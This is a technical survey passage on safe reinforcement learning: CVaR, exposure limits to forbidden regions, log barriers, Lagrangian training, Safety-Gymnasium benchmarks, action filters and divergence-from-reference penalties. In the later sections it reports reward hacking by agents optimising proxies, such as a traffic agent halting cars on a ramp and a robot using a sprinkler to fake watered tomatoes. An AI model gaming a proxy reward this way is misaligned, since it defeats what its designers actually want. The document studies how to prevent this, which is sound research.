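Choi's robot finishes learning before its operator adjusts its degree of caution. Rojas and Lee ask which risk measures suit an agent that never stops learning. They require that the agent can calculate its risk from a limited memory, and that new observations and changes in its attitude to risk keep influencing its behaviour. They argue that a static measure fails because an endless episode needs endless memory, while a fixed end date makes everything after it irrelevant.

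They also reject nested measures, arguing that time consistency stops new observations from changing how risky one option is relative to another. This argument seems too strong. Time consistency requires only that if one option will look at least as good as another whatever happens next, it also looks at least as good now. A particular observation can still reverse the ranking.

Their alternative is the long-run average of the risk of each step's reward, which an agent can estimate from recent experience. They tested it with two states, one with the better mean reward and the other with the better CVaR. They lowered the CVaR level from nearly 1 to nearly 0 during learning, and over 50 runs the agent switched from the first state to the second. The agent had to learn the new behaviour, whereas Choi's robot responds at once, but only within the range of levels it trained on.

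Measuring risk step by step also causes a problem that arose with local volatility. If the delivery robot's trips are treated as one long stream of steps, the detour's CVaR per step at 20% is 0, because half its steps give no reward, while the gamble's is 0.2. The agent would therefore rank the gamble above the detour, even though the detour returns 8 every time. Over whole trips, CVaR at the same level is 8 for the detour and 2 for the gamble.

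### A danger missing from the reward

Lowering $\alpha$ made Choi's robot safer because it had lost 10 points for each collision in training. Lowering $\alpha$ would also make the delivery robot safer if the crossing sometimes reduced its reward. If, as before, a vehicle hits it on one direct trip in ten and the return drops from 10 to −10, the direct route's CVaR at 10% is −10, and a cautious robot takes the detour.

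But the rarer the harm, the lower $\alpha$ has to be. If the accident happens on one trip in a thousand, the direct route's CVaR at 10% is 9.8, and the robot switches to the detour only when $\alpha$ is below 1%. With $\alpha$ that low, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of a 400-episode training batch contains fewer than four episodes. About two in three such batches contain no accident.

When the operator simply declares the crossing dangerous after training, the direct route still has a CVaR of 10 at every level, so changing the level does not make the robot avoid it. An adjustable level lets an owner change how much bad outcomes count, but the reward determines which outcomes are bad. If the office had closed one of its corridors to robots after training, Choi's robot would have had no more reason to avoid it at a level of 0.25 than at 1, though it would have been less likely to collide with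 something there at 0.25.

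## Barrier exposure in navigation around forbidden regions

A penalty on time spent in the closed corridor would give the robot a reason to stay out. Barrier exposure measures that time. It is the share of a policy's occupancy that falls in a region $B$ that someone has declared dangerous:

$$d^\pi(B) = \sum_{s \in B}\sum_a d^\pi(s,a).$$

The reward doesn't appear in this formula. The region can be any set of states, so if the state includes the robot's speed, the region could be all states where the robot moves faster than two metres a second.

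When the operator declares the crossing dangerous, the delivery routes score as follows.

| Route | Exposure | Mean return | CVaR at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Gamble | 0 | 10 | −8 |

A limit of 0.2 on exposure rules out the direct route. The detour and the gamble have equal exposure, so the robot takes the gamble, which has the higher expected return. It then keeps away from the crossing, but one trip in ten returns −8. An operator who wants to avoid both the crossing and the bad trips needs a second limit. For instance, also requiring CVaR at 10% to be at least 0 would leave only the detour.

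### The log barrier

One way to enforce the limit is a penalty that grows without bound as exposure approaches it. With $\tau$ for the limit on exposure, Chehade and colleagues write this log barrier as

$$\rho(d) = -\log\big(\tau - d(B)\big), \qquad d(B) < \tau.$$

Zhang and colleagues state the same penalty in terms of time spent in the safe region, which is 1 minus the exposure. The penalty is convex because exposure is linear in the occupancy and the negative logarithm is convex. For a limit of 0.2, the penalty takes these values.

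| Exposure | Penalty | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.61 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.19 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 0.199 | 6.91 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 or more | undefined, treated as infinite | none |

Unlike a plain limit, the log barrier also penalises exposure below the limit. Suppose the gamble is closed and the robot can choose at random between the direct route and the detour before each trip. Under a plain limit of 0.2, it does best to take the direct route on two trips out of three, for a mean return of 9.33. With the log barrier and a penalty weight of 1, the best exposure is 0.05, or one direct trip in six. With a weight of 0.1, the best exposure is 0.185. The weight therefore sets the margin the agent keeps from the limit. For a similar barrier that covers minimum returns on several jobs, Zhang and colleagues write that a large enough weight makes the policy meet every requirement. In an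 exact solution, any positive weight does so, because the penalty is infinite wherever a requirement fails.

The log barrier can't rank policies that are over the limit. With a limit of 0.2, it treats exposures of 0.21 and 0.9 as equally unacceptable, although an operator with no policy under the limit would want to know which is lower. It also magnifies errors in the estimated exposure. If the true exposure is 0.19, an estimate of 0.199 raises the penalty by half, and an estimate of 0.201 leaves it undefined. For this reason, the guarantees of Chehade and colleagues require exposures to stay a fixed distance below the limit.

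### A primal-dual method for convex risks

If the dynamics are known and there are few states, an exposure limit can be added as a linear constraint to the linear program over occupancies, and a standard solver finds the best policy. Zhang and colleagues' primal-dual method works when the dynamics are unknown, but it requires a simulator that returns a next state and a reward for any state and action. It handles any convex risk measure whose slope is bounded.

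The method gives every state a price $v(s)$ for breaking the flow conditions, then looks for the table $d$ and the prices that balance in

$$L(d,v) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') - v(s)\Big] + \sum_s \mu_0(s)v(s) - c\,\rho(d).$$

The table should make $L$ as large as possible and the prices should make it as small as possible. The method repeats four steps:

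1. It draws a state and action, mostly in proportion to the current table, but with a small uniform share so that every pair has a chance of coming up.
2. The simulator returns a next state $s'$ and a reward $r$.
3. The method adjusts the weight of the sampled pair according to $r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)$, lowers the weight of every pair that adds to the risk, and rescales the table so that it adds up to the right total.
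4. It raises the price of $s$, and lowers the price of $s'$ and of a randomly drawn starting state.

The last step enforces the requirement that the time the table gives each state match the time accounted for by arrivals and starts. If a state has too much time, its penalty keeps rising, which makes the state-action pairs there less favorable. The method outputs the average of all the tables, and dividing each entry in that average by the total for its state gives the policy.

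For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalised return grows as

$$T = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|S||A|\,\log(|S||A|)\,(1+2c\sigma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\sigma$ is the largest slope of the risk measure. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 10,000 times as many. On a ten-by-ten grid with four moves, the formula gives about 2.4 billion for $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and no risk term, leaving out the unknown constant. The bound covers the worst case, so it is more useful for seeing how the work grows than for planning a run.

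The bound doesn't apply to the log barrier as it stands, because the barrier's slope has no upper limit. In this formula's units, the slope is $(1-\gamma)/(\tau - d(B))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, letting the exposure come within 0.001 of the limit instead of 0.1 multiplies the number of samples by about 4,500. The method also starts from a uniform table, so if a quarter of the squares are dangerous and the limit is 0.2, the penalty is undefined before the first step. A designer could replace the last stretch of the barrier with a straight line, which restores the bound but makes it possible to exceed the limit. Zhang and colleagues also propose penalising the highest exposure among several danger regions, which they call peak risk. The slope of this penalty is bounded, so the theorem applies directly. Their experiments tested volatility and divergence from a reference, but neither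 of these exposure penalties.

### Exposure and hit probability

Hit probability is the chance that an episode enters the region at least once, and it can differ widely from exposure. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and a policy that enters the region for one step, at step 300 of every episode. Its hit probability is 1, but its exposure is $0.01 \times 0.99^{300}$, or about 0.0005. Another policy spends the first 300 steps inside the region in one episode out of 1,000 and never enters it in the others. Its hit probability is only 0.001, but its exposure is about 0.00095, almost twice that of the first policy.

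If the danger is radiation or wear, the total time in the forbidden region matters, and exposure is a good measure of it. If one entry can destroy the robot, the operator needs the hit probability. In principle, a low enough exposure guarantees a low hit probability. Without discounting, the hit probability is at most the exposure times the number of steps, so an exposure below 0.01 keeps it below 10% on a ten-step delivery trip. With discounting, this approach becomes impractical because a single late entry has almost no weight. For episodes of 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the exposure would have to be below about 0.00000004 to guarantee the same 10% limit.

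A designer can instead add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already entered the region. The hit probability is then the expected number of first entries. Without discounting, this number is linear in the occupancy of the problem with the flag, so the same linear program can limit it.

### Training with a multiplier

Most researchers who use neural networks limit exposure through a cost signal. The environment returns a reward and a cost at each step, and the agent has to keep its average total cost per episode below a limit. If each step in the forbidden region has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, the total cost is the number of steps spent in the region. A limit of 25 in a 1,000-step episode then allows an average undiscounted exposure of 0.025.

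The usual method is the Lagrangian approach, in which the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight, now called the multiplier $\lambda$, during training. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe the version for agents that learn from stored experience:

1. The agent acts, and stores each state, action, reward, cost and next state.
2. One network learns to predict the future reward of an action, and another learns to predict its future cost.
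3. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times the predicted cost.
4. It changes the multiplier in proportion to the predicted cost minus the limit, but never below 0.

$\lambda$ then tends to oscillate, as it does for the delivery robot. Suppose that the gamble is closed, the limit on exposure is 0.2, and $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes by ten times the excess after each trip. The direct route scores $10 - 0.3\lambda$ and the detour scores 8, so the robot takes the direct route until $\lambda$ passes 6.67. Each direct trip exceeds the limit by 0.1 and raises $\lambda$ by 1. After seven trips $\lambda$ is 7, and the robot takes the detour. That trip is 0.2 under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to 5. The robot then takes the direct route twice, which brings $\lambda$ back to 7.

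From then on the robot makes two direct trips for every detour. Its average exposure is exactly 0.2 and its average return is 9.33, the best possible under the limit. However, if someone stopped training and kept the latest policy, there would be a two in three chance that it was the direct route, which breaks the limit on every trip.

Neural networks change more gradually, but Liu and colleagues attribute the swings in their training to the same cause. Once the policy is within the limit, the multiplier falls, the reward dominates and the policy exceeds the limit again. The researchers suspect that the network predicting rewards makes the swings worse, because it was trained mostly on unsafe behaviour and its estimates inside the limit may be poor.

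The remedy adds a second multiplier that never falls. When the predicted cost of the policy's action is over the limit, the algorithm tries small random changes to the action and picks one that lowers the predicted excess while staying close to the original. It then trains the policy towards the altered action, with a strength set by the second multiplier. Because this strength doesn't fade while the policy is safe, the correction applies at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again. The robot still carries out the original action, so the remedy guides training but doesn't block unsafe actions.

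### Robots, hazards and a cost limit

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 as a common test for such methods. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, because the software connecting Safety Gym to its physics simulator was no longer supported. They kept the three original robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) and added others, including a racing car and an ant. They also supplied implementations of 16 algorithms.

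In the Goal task, the robot drives to a target, which moves to a new place each time the robot arrives. In Push, it moves a box to the target, and in Button, it touches whichever button is highlighted. In Circle, it gets reward for moving along a circle, part of which lies outside the permitted area. In the Velocity tasks, walking and running robots get more reward by going faster but must stay within a speed limit.

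The costs come from several sources. Hazards are areas on the floor that the robot can enter but shouldn't, so they are the closest match to barrier exposure. Pillars are solid, vases are fragile objects that the robot must not touch or move, and "gremlins" are moving obstacles.

Liu and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested each policy in 100 episodes. The table gives mean reward and cost at three cost limits in the Goal task with the Point robot. SAC and TD3 are standard algorithms with a multiplier added. CVPO alternates between finding better actions within the cost limit and fitting the policy to them.

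| Method | Limit 25: reward, cost | Limit 15: reward, cost | Limit 5: reward, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3, multiplier | 23.5, 24.1 | 23.9, 15.8 | 22.7, 4.1 |
| SAC, multiplier | 20.6, 21.3 | 17.5, 11.7 | 17.6, 5.1 |
| CVPO | 26.8, 24.9 | 26.4, 17.8 | 25.8, 7.3 |
| TD3, SGPC | 23.3, 9.6 | 22.7, 6.3 | 22.1, 3.0 |
| SAC, SGPC | 25.6, 12.6 | 19.4, 4.1 | 18.7, 1.8 |

Cutting the cost limit to a fifth reduced TD3's reward by only 3%. CVPO had the highest reward at every limit but exceeded the two stricter ones. TD3's average cost of 24.1 met the limit of 25, but its standard deviation was 22, so TD3 must have exceeded the limit in many episodes.

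The SGPC agents stayed far below the limit, which Liu and colleagues present as a better balance between reward and safety. On this task, a stricter limit would have worked as well, since ordinary TD3 with a limit of 5 had less than half the cost of TD3 with SGPC at a limit of 25 and earned almost the same reward. The case for SGPC is stronger on the running robots. On Hopper with a limit of 5, ordinary TD3 had a mean cost of 390, compared with 0.5 for TD3 with SGPC, and earned slightly less reward.

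Some failures were confined to a few seeds. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, ordinary SAC had a mean cost of 195 and a standard deviation of 389. Those figures would fit four runs that stayed within the speed limit and a fifth that exceeded it almost all the time. A mean over five seeds is a poor guide to the result of a single training run.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with a much faster simulator. Its navigation and velocity tasks descend from Safety-Gymnasium, and it adds new ones such as walking under a low ceiling. The uncertainty in a method's final score was about ±90% of the score with two seeds and ±22% with five, and more seeds reduced it only a little further. Most of the comparisons used ten seeds and 500 million training steps.

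One comparison covered seven constrained methods and the unconstrained algorithm PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25. PPO with a multiplier met the limit in 23 of the 24 cases, more than any other method, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O, which raises a cost penalty when the agent breaks the limit, had the highest reward in eight cases but met the limit in only 17.

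The ranking also depended on how much PPO could change the policy in each update, a setting unrelated to safety. When Tomilin and colleagues allowed only smaller changes, three methods that had earned rewards between 25 and 34 on a pushing task rose to about 81 and overtook the previous leader. Agents that saw camera images instead of sensor readings earned less reward and kept to the limit less reliably. On five of the eight tasks, no agent learned anything useful from images.

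### When no violation is acceptable

An average cost limit of 25 lets the agent spend some time in the hazards on every trip. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety-Gymnasium is built around such average budgets, while its own method imposes a survival constraint at each step. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive limit makes no sense when any violation is a catastrophe, so they set it to 0. Meeting that limit makes both exposure and hit probability 0, because costs can't be negative and can therefore average 0 only if episodes incur a cost with probability 0.

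The ordinary multiplier works badly when the limit is 0. The agent can never be under the limit, so the multiplier can only rise, and the result depends heavily on its starting value. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) reduces cost without regard to reward whenever the policy is over the limit, which can leave the agent safe but useless. Wagner and colleagues' method calculates the largest reduction in cost that a small policy change could achieve, requires each update to achieve only three quarters of that, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward.

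The results include both the share of episodes without any violation and the mean cost, so they measure hit probability separately from exposure. They cover the Point robot's Goal task at its hardest level, and the second method builds on standard TRPO.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO, multiplier | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
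| PPO, multiplier | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| P3O | 0.05 | 36 | 64% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

SB-TRPO and TRPO with a multiplier had almost the same mean cost, but TRPO with a multiplier had violations in fewer episodes (21% against 32%) and a higher average cost in those episodes (about 80 against 56). P3O had twice the mean cost of SB-TRPO, with nearly the same share of episodes without a violation. The two measures rank these five methods in the same order, but the gaps between methods depend on the measure. Results varied considerably between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

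The agents with the most violation-free episodes did almost nothing useful. CPO's reward was negative, yet one episode in seven still had a violation. Wagner and colleagues conclude that no method comes close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and recommend adding a safeguard when the policy is in use. In a later comparison by Chehade and colleagues, a PPO agent trained with a constraint also missed its target for hit probability.

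### Filtering each action

One such safeguard is a control barrier function, which checks every action before the robot carries it out. Despite the similar name, it has little to do with the log barrier, which penalises an average over whole episodes.

The designer chooses a function $h$ that is at least 0 in safe states and negative in dangerous ones, and needs a model $f$ that predicts the next state. For some number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the action $a$ has to satisfy

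$$h\big(f(s,a)\big) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s).$$

If the policy proposes an action that fails this test, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes. If the model is right and the robot starts in a safe state, $h$ can shrink by at most a fraction $\kappa$ per step and never becomes negative, so the robot stays in safe states and the hit probability is 0.

Suppose a robot sets its speed every tenth of a second and $h$ is its distance in metres from the forbidden region. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the condition limits its approach speed to $h$ metres per second. The robot can approach at up to two metres per second from two metres away, but must slow to half a metre per second by the time it is half a metre away.

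This choice of $h$ works only if the robot can change speed instantly. A robot that brakes at one metre per second squared needs two metres to stop from two metres per second, so at that speed it is unsafe 1.5 metres from the region. For this robot, $h$ has to be the distance minus the stopping distance. A new map therefore requires a new $h$, and the model must be used to check that from every state with $h \ge 0$ some available action satisfies the condition. This check can fail when two regions are close together, because the robot may have actions that satisfy the condition for each region separately but none that satisfies it for both.

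The policy needs no retraining, but the filter doesn't plan a new route. If an operator put a filter around the crossing, a robot following the direct route would stop at the edge and wait there, so its exposure would be 0 but it would make no deliveries.

Barrier certificates are a related tool for checking a policy without altering its actions. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) count a state as safe if a function $B$ is at least 0 at that state and at the next state under the current policy. Classical proofs of this kind require a known model of the dynamics. Prashant and Easwaran instead sample episodes and derive upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation. These bounds hold with a chosen confidence as long as the episodes in deployment resemble those in training.

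Filters can also help during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that on Safety-Gymnasium, even approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations, and agents trained with them matched or outperformed ordinary constrained methods. The filters must be permissive enough to leave good actions available.

### New maps and new limits

Exposure is easy to recalculate when only the map changes, because the robot doesn't have to make another trip. If the operator reopens the crossing and closes the side street, the exposures become 0 for the direct route, 0.5 for the detour and 0.6 for the gamble. If only the limit changes, the exposures stay the same. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.35 therefore readmits the direct route with its original exposure of 0.3.

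This works only if the stored occupancy is detailed enough. The delivery robot's table lists time by place, so the operator would need the recorded positions to calculate the exposure to the northern half of the corridor. The hit probability also requires records of whole episodes, since the table doesn't show which steps belonged to the same trip. If the limit is strict, there may be too few records to check it. A policy that enters a region on 3% of its trips has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trips in a row without entering it.

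Some changes that seem only to alter the map make the stored occupancies invalid. Drawing a line on the map doesn't affect how the robot moves, but building a fence around the crossing changes the dynamics. Safety-Gymnasium robots steer by the hazards they detect, so moving a hazard changes their behaviour even under the same policy. After adding a fence or moving a hazard, the operator has to collect new episodes, but not necessarily retrain.

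A policy trained with a multiplier is tied more closely to its original requirements. The network that predicts cost was trained on the old hazards, so the agent needs further training to adapt to a different cost signal. Liu and colleagues trained separate agents for limits of 25, 15 and 5, although one policy can also be trained to take the limit as an input.

Retraining is necessary when no mixture of existing policies meets the requirement. Suppose the operator closes both the crossing and the side street, with an exposure limit of 0.2 for each. None of the three routes meets both limits on its own. But a robot that takes the direct route on five trips out of eight and the detour on the other three has an exposure of 0.1875 to each place, so it meets both limits, even though every trip enters one of the two places. If the limit of 0.2 instead applies to the two places together, every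 route and every mixture has an exposure of at least 0.3, so someone has to train a new policy.

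## Divergence from a reference behaviour in control tasks

An operator can only close a road after realising that it is dangerous. People who can't list every danger may still know a way of behaving that they trust, such as that of an experienced driver or an older controller. They can then penalise the agent for departing from this reference. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes,

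$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution $p$ from a reference distribution $q$ is zero when the two are identical and infinite when $p$ gives some probability to an outcome that $q$ rules out. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In their work on caution, Zhang and colleagues penalize the KL divergence between occupancies, $\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,\bar d)$, where $d^\pi$ is the occupancy of the policy and $\bar d$ is that of the reference. If the records show which states the reference visited but not which actions it took, they compare only the share of time spent in each state.

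Suppose the delivery robot spends 0.6 of its time in the corridor, 0.3 at the crossing and 0.1 in the side street under the reference behaviour. Comparing the share of time spent in each place gives these scores.

| Route | Mean return | Exposure to the crossing | KL from the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 10 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Gamble | 10 | 0 | 0.91 |

No route has a higher mean return or a lower divergence than the direct one, so the penalty favours the direct route at every weight, even though it passes through a danger declared after the reference was set. If the robot may mix routes, it can lower its divergence to 0.006 by taking the gamble on one trip in six. Its mean return stays at 10, but it still spends a quarter of its time at the crossing, and one trip in sixty now returns −8.

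The KL divergence also penalises omissions only lightly. If the reference spends 1% of its time checking its brakes, an agent that never checks them but otherwise divides its time in the same proportions has a divergence of only $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01. The penalty mostly discourages behaviour that is rare in the reference, so a designer who cares about a particular habit needs a separate requirement for it.

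### Comparing actions or comparing places

A simpler penalty compares action choices. In each state that the agent reaches, it takes the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the reference's, then averages over the agent's states:

$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The divergence between a policy's action choices and those of a reference policy is easy to calculate when both policies' action probabilities are known, and developers of language models use a penalty of this kind. In control tasks, however, small differences in action choices can add up to large differences in where the agent ends up.

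Suppose that at each step the reference takes some irreversible action with probability 0.001 and the agent takes it with probability 0.01. While the action is still available, the divergence between their choices is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014 \text{ nats}.$$

Over 100 steps, the agent takes the action in 63% of episodes and the reference in 10%.

Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging. The agent faces the choice about 63 times in a typical episode, so the KL divergence between whole episodes is about 0.89 nats, but averaged over 100 steps it is only 0.009 nats per step. The agent has already taken the irreversible action in 37% of its steps, compared with 5% for the reference, so the KL divergence in occupancy is 0.49 nats.

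The occupancy divergence is always at most the discounted sum of the action divergences. Suppose again that someone stops the agent after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The discounted sum is then the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions of whole stopped episodes. The occupancy describes only the last state and action of such an episode, and discarding information never increases a KL divergence. However, the discounted sum is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average action divergence, or 100 times at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the occupancy can change a lot even when the average is small.

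*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that for almost any fixed penalty on the average action divergence, there is an environment in which an agent can improve its penalised score and still do worse than the reference at what the designer wanted. In the environment used for the proof, the agent can move from a good place to a bad one, from which it never returns. The reference makes this move with probability $1-\gamma$ per step, and a second policy makes it with twice that probability. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the two policies choose almost identical actions, but of the time spent in the two places, the reference spends half in the bad one and the second policy about two thirds. Because $\gamma$ is chosen after the penalty is fixed, the proof does not settle whether a penalty weight that grows with the length of the task would work.

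### A region that no longer costs anything

Zhang and colleagues tested how a penalty on occupancies can affect an agent when the grid changes. The reference was the occupancy of an ordinary risk-neutral agent. On its training grid, that agent lost 5 points per step in one region, gained 0.3 in a safe area and gained 1 at the goal. It moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.4.

The researchers then changed the grid so that entering the region carried no penalty and the chosen move succeeded with probability 0.6. An agent trained on the new grid for expected return alone went through the region, while one trained with a KL penalty for diverging from the old occupancy avoided it and learned faster.

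The researchers compare this to a mouse that refuses food from an electrified supply even after someone has switched off the current. Such avoidance is useful if the region is still dangerous and the new reward merely omits the danger, because the old reference supplies information that the designer forgot. It is needless if the region has become safe. The penalty is the same in both cases because the old occupancy records where the reference went but not why.

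The agent also gave up little by staying out of the region in this test, since the region now gave no reward and the safe area still gave 0.3. A more informative test would have been to place something valuable in the region and measure how large a reward the agent turned down.

The reference occupancy recorded at 0.4 may not match that of any policy under the new movement probabilities at 0.6. Even an exact copy of the old policy would then incur an occupancy penalty. An action penalty would be 0 for the copy under any dynamics, although the same choices might now lead it into the region.

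### When the reward is only a stand-in

Laidlaw and colleagues use a reference to guard against mistakes in the reward. Designers often train an agent on a proxy, a reward that only approximates what they want. In a traffic simulator, an agent trained on average speed, a plausible proxy for short journeys, stopped its car on a motorway on-ramp. Traffic on the main road then moved faster, while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues define this problem, known as reward hacking, as earning less true reward than the reference while optimising a proxy.

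Their definition of a proxy requires only that it correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference visits. Elsewhere it may be arbitrarily wrong. They therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence between occupancies:

$$\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,\bar d) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d^\pi(s,a)-\bar d(s,a)\big)^2}{\bar d(s,a)}.$$

Let $r > 0$ be the correlation. Let $P$ be the policy's gain over the reference in mean proxy reward per step, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference, and let $T$ be the corresponding gain in true reward. Their main theorem applies to any policy that visits only states and actions the reference also visits:

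$$T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,\bar d)}\Big).$$

The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. The proxy minus $r$ times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the reference. Under the new policy, its mean is $P - rT$. This mean differs from 0 only because the occupancy changed, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it differs by at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives the theorem.

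Suppose $P = 0.7$ and the divergence is 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.6, the lower bound is −0.17, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

The chi-squared divergence also weights unfamiliar behaviour more heavily than KL does. If the agent visits a state ten times as often as the reference does, the logarithm in the KL divergence is 2.3 and the ratio in the chi-squared divergence is 10. If it visits a thousand times as often, they are 6.9 and 1,000. For the delivery robot, the chi-squared divergence is 0.12 for the direct route, 1.92 for the detour and 2.87 for the gamble. The order is the same as before, but the gap between the direct route and the others is much larger.

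The theorem compares the agent only with the reference, so if the reference drives through a dangerous crossing, a policy that does the same can satisfy the bound. The bound may also be too pessimistic to be useful. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, the researchers construct a task where some policy improves both rewards without leaving familiar states and actions, yet no policy makes the bound positive.

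### Traffic, lockdowns, insulin and tomatoes

Large simulations have too many states for a table of occupancies, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference's. An optimal discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies. The agent trains with PPO for a while on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to that ratio, and then the discriminator trains again on new episodes. The researchers call this procedure occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

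Besides the traffic simulator, they tested it on three other control tasks:

- In a simulated pandemic, the agent sets the level of lockdown. The proxy leaves out the political cost, and the reference imitates a mixture of hand-designed strategies and ones that governments used.
- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The true reward measures the risk to health, but the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The reference imitates a standard controller.
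- In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes. On one square, a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. The reference is a policy trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of a random move.

The reference in the traffic task imitates a common model of human driving. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with each method at its best penalty weight. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands, and higher is better for every task.

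| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the reference) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

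The insulin task shows most clearly why comparing occupancies matters. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the reference in each state makes similar choices, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. None of the 21 combinations of divergence and weight tested for the action penalty improved on the reference. With the chi-squared occupancy penalty, the agent closed about 86% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward.

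In traffic, the action penalty did nearly as well as the occupancy penalties. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was also small except in the tomato grid, and KL did better in the pandemic task when the penalty compared states alone (−10.24 against −10.68 for chi-squared). The evidence for comparing occupancies is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing chi-squared. In the tomato grid, two of the chi-squared versions beat training on the true reward, so the true-reward row of the table is not a strict upper limit.

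Even the best pandemic result closed only about a fifth of the gap to training on the true reward. Much better strategies exist in that simulator, but they are probably unlike what governments did, and a penalty for departing from government practice makes them hard to reach.

The weight is hard to choose in practice. The theorem suggests $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward. A designer can measure $\sigma$, but not $r$ without knowing the true reward. In the traffic, insulin and tomato tasks, the best chi-squared weight was a fifth of $\sigma$, which matches the formula only if $r$ is about 0.98. In the insulin task, three of the seven weights improved on the reference, but the largest gave −113.3, well below the reference's −72.6. An exact solution would move closer to the reference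 as the weight grew, so this shortfall must come from the discriminator or the training.

The researchers also used the true reward to pick the best weight, which a designer with only a proxy could not do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise used the true reward to choose divergence measures and weights for the reference-based methods, but did not give its own method this advantage. These results show how well a penalty can work when its weight is well chosen, so a designer who has to guess the weight should expect worse results.

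### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that ORPO optimises a single proxy and gives only a weak guarantee against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. They calculate that worst case exactly. In the notation above, the guaranteed gain is

$$T_{\text{worst}} = rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,\bar d) - P^2}.$$

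After rescaling, the true reward is $r$ times the proxy plus a part uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference. The portion $P^2$ of the total change in occupancy lines up with the proxy, so its effect is known. In the worst case, the uncorrelated part of the reward is directly opposed to the rest of the change.

For the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.125 to about 0.13. Both bounds are positive exactly when $P$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so they guarantee improvement for the same policies. They can still rank policies differently, and the older bound can be far too pessimistic when the correlation is low. With $r = 0.1$, $P = 0$ and a divergence of 4, it allows a loss of 19.9 standard deviations, while the true worst case is 1.99.

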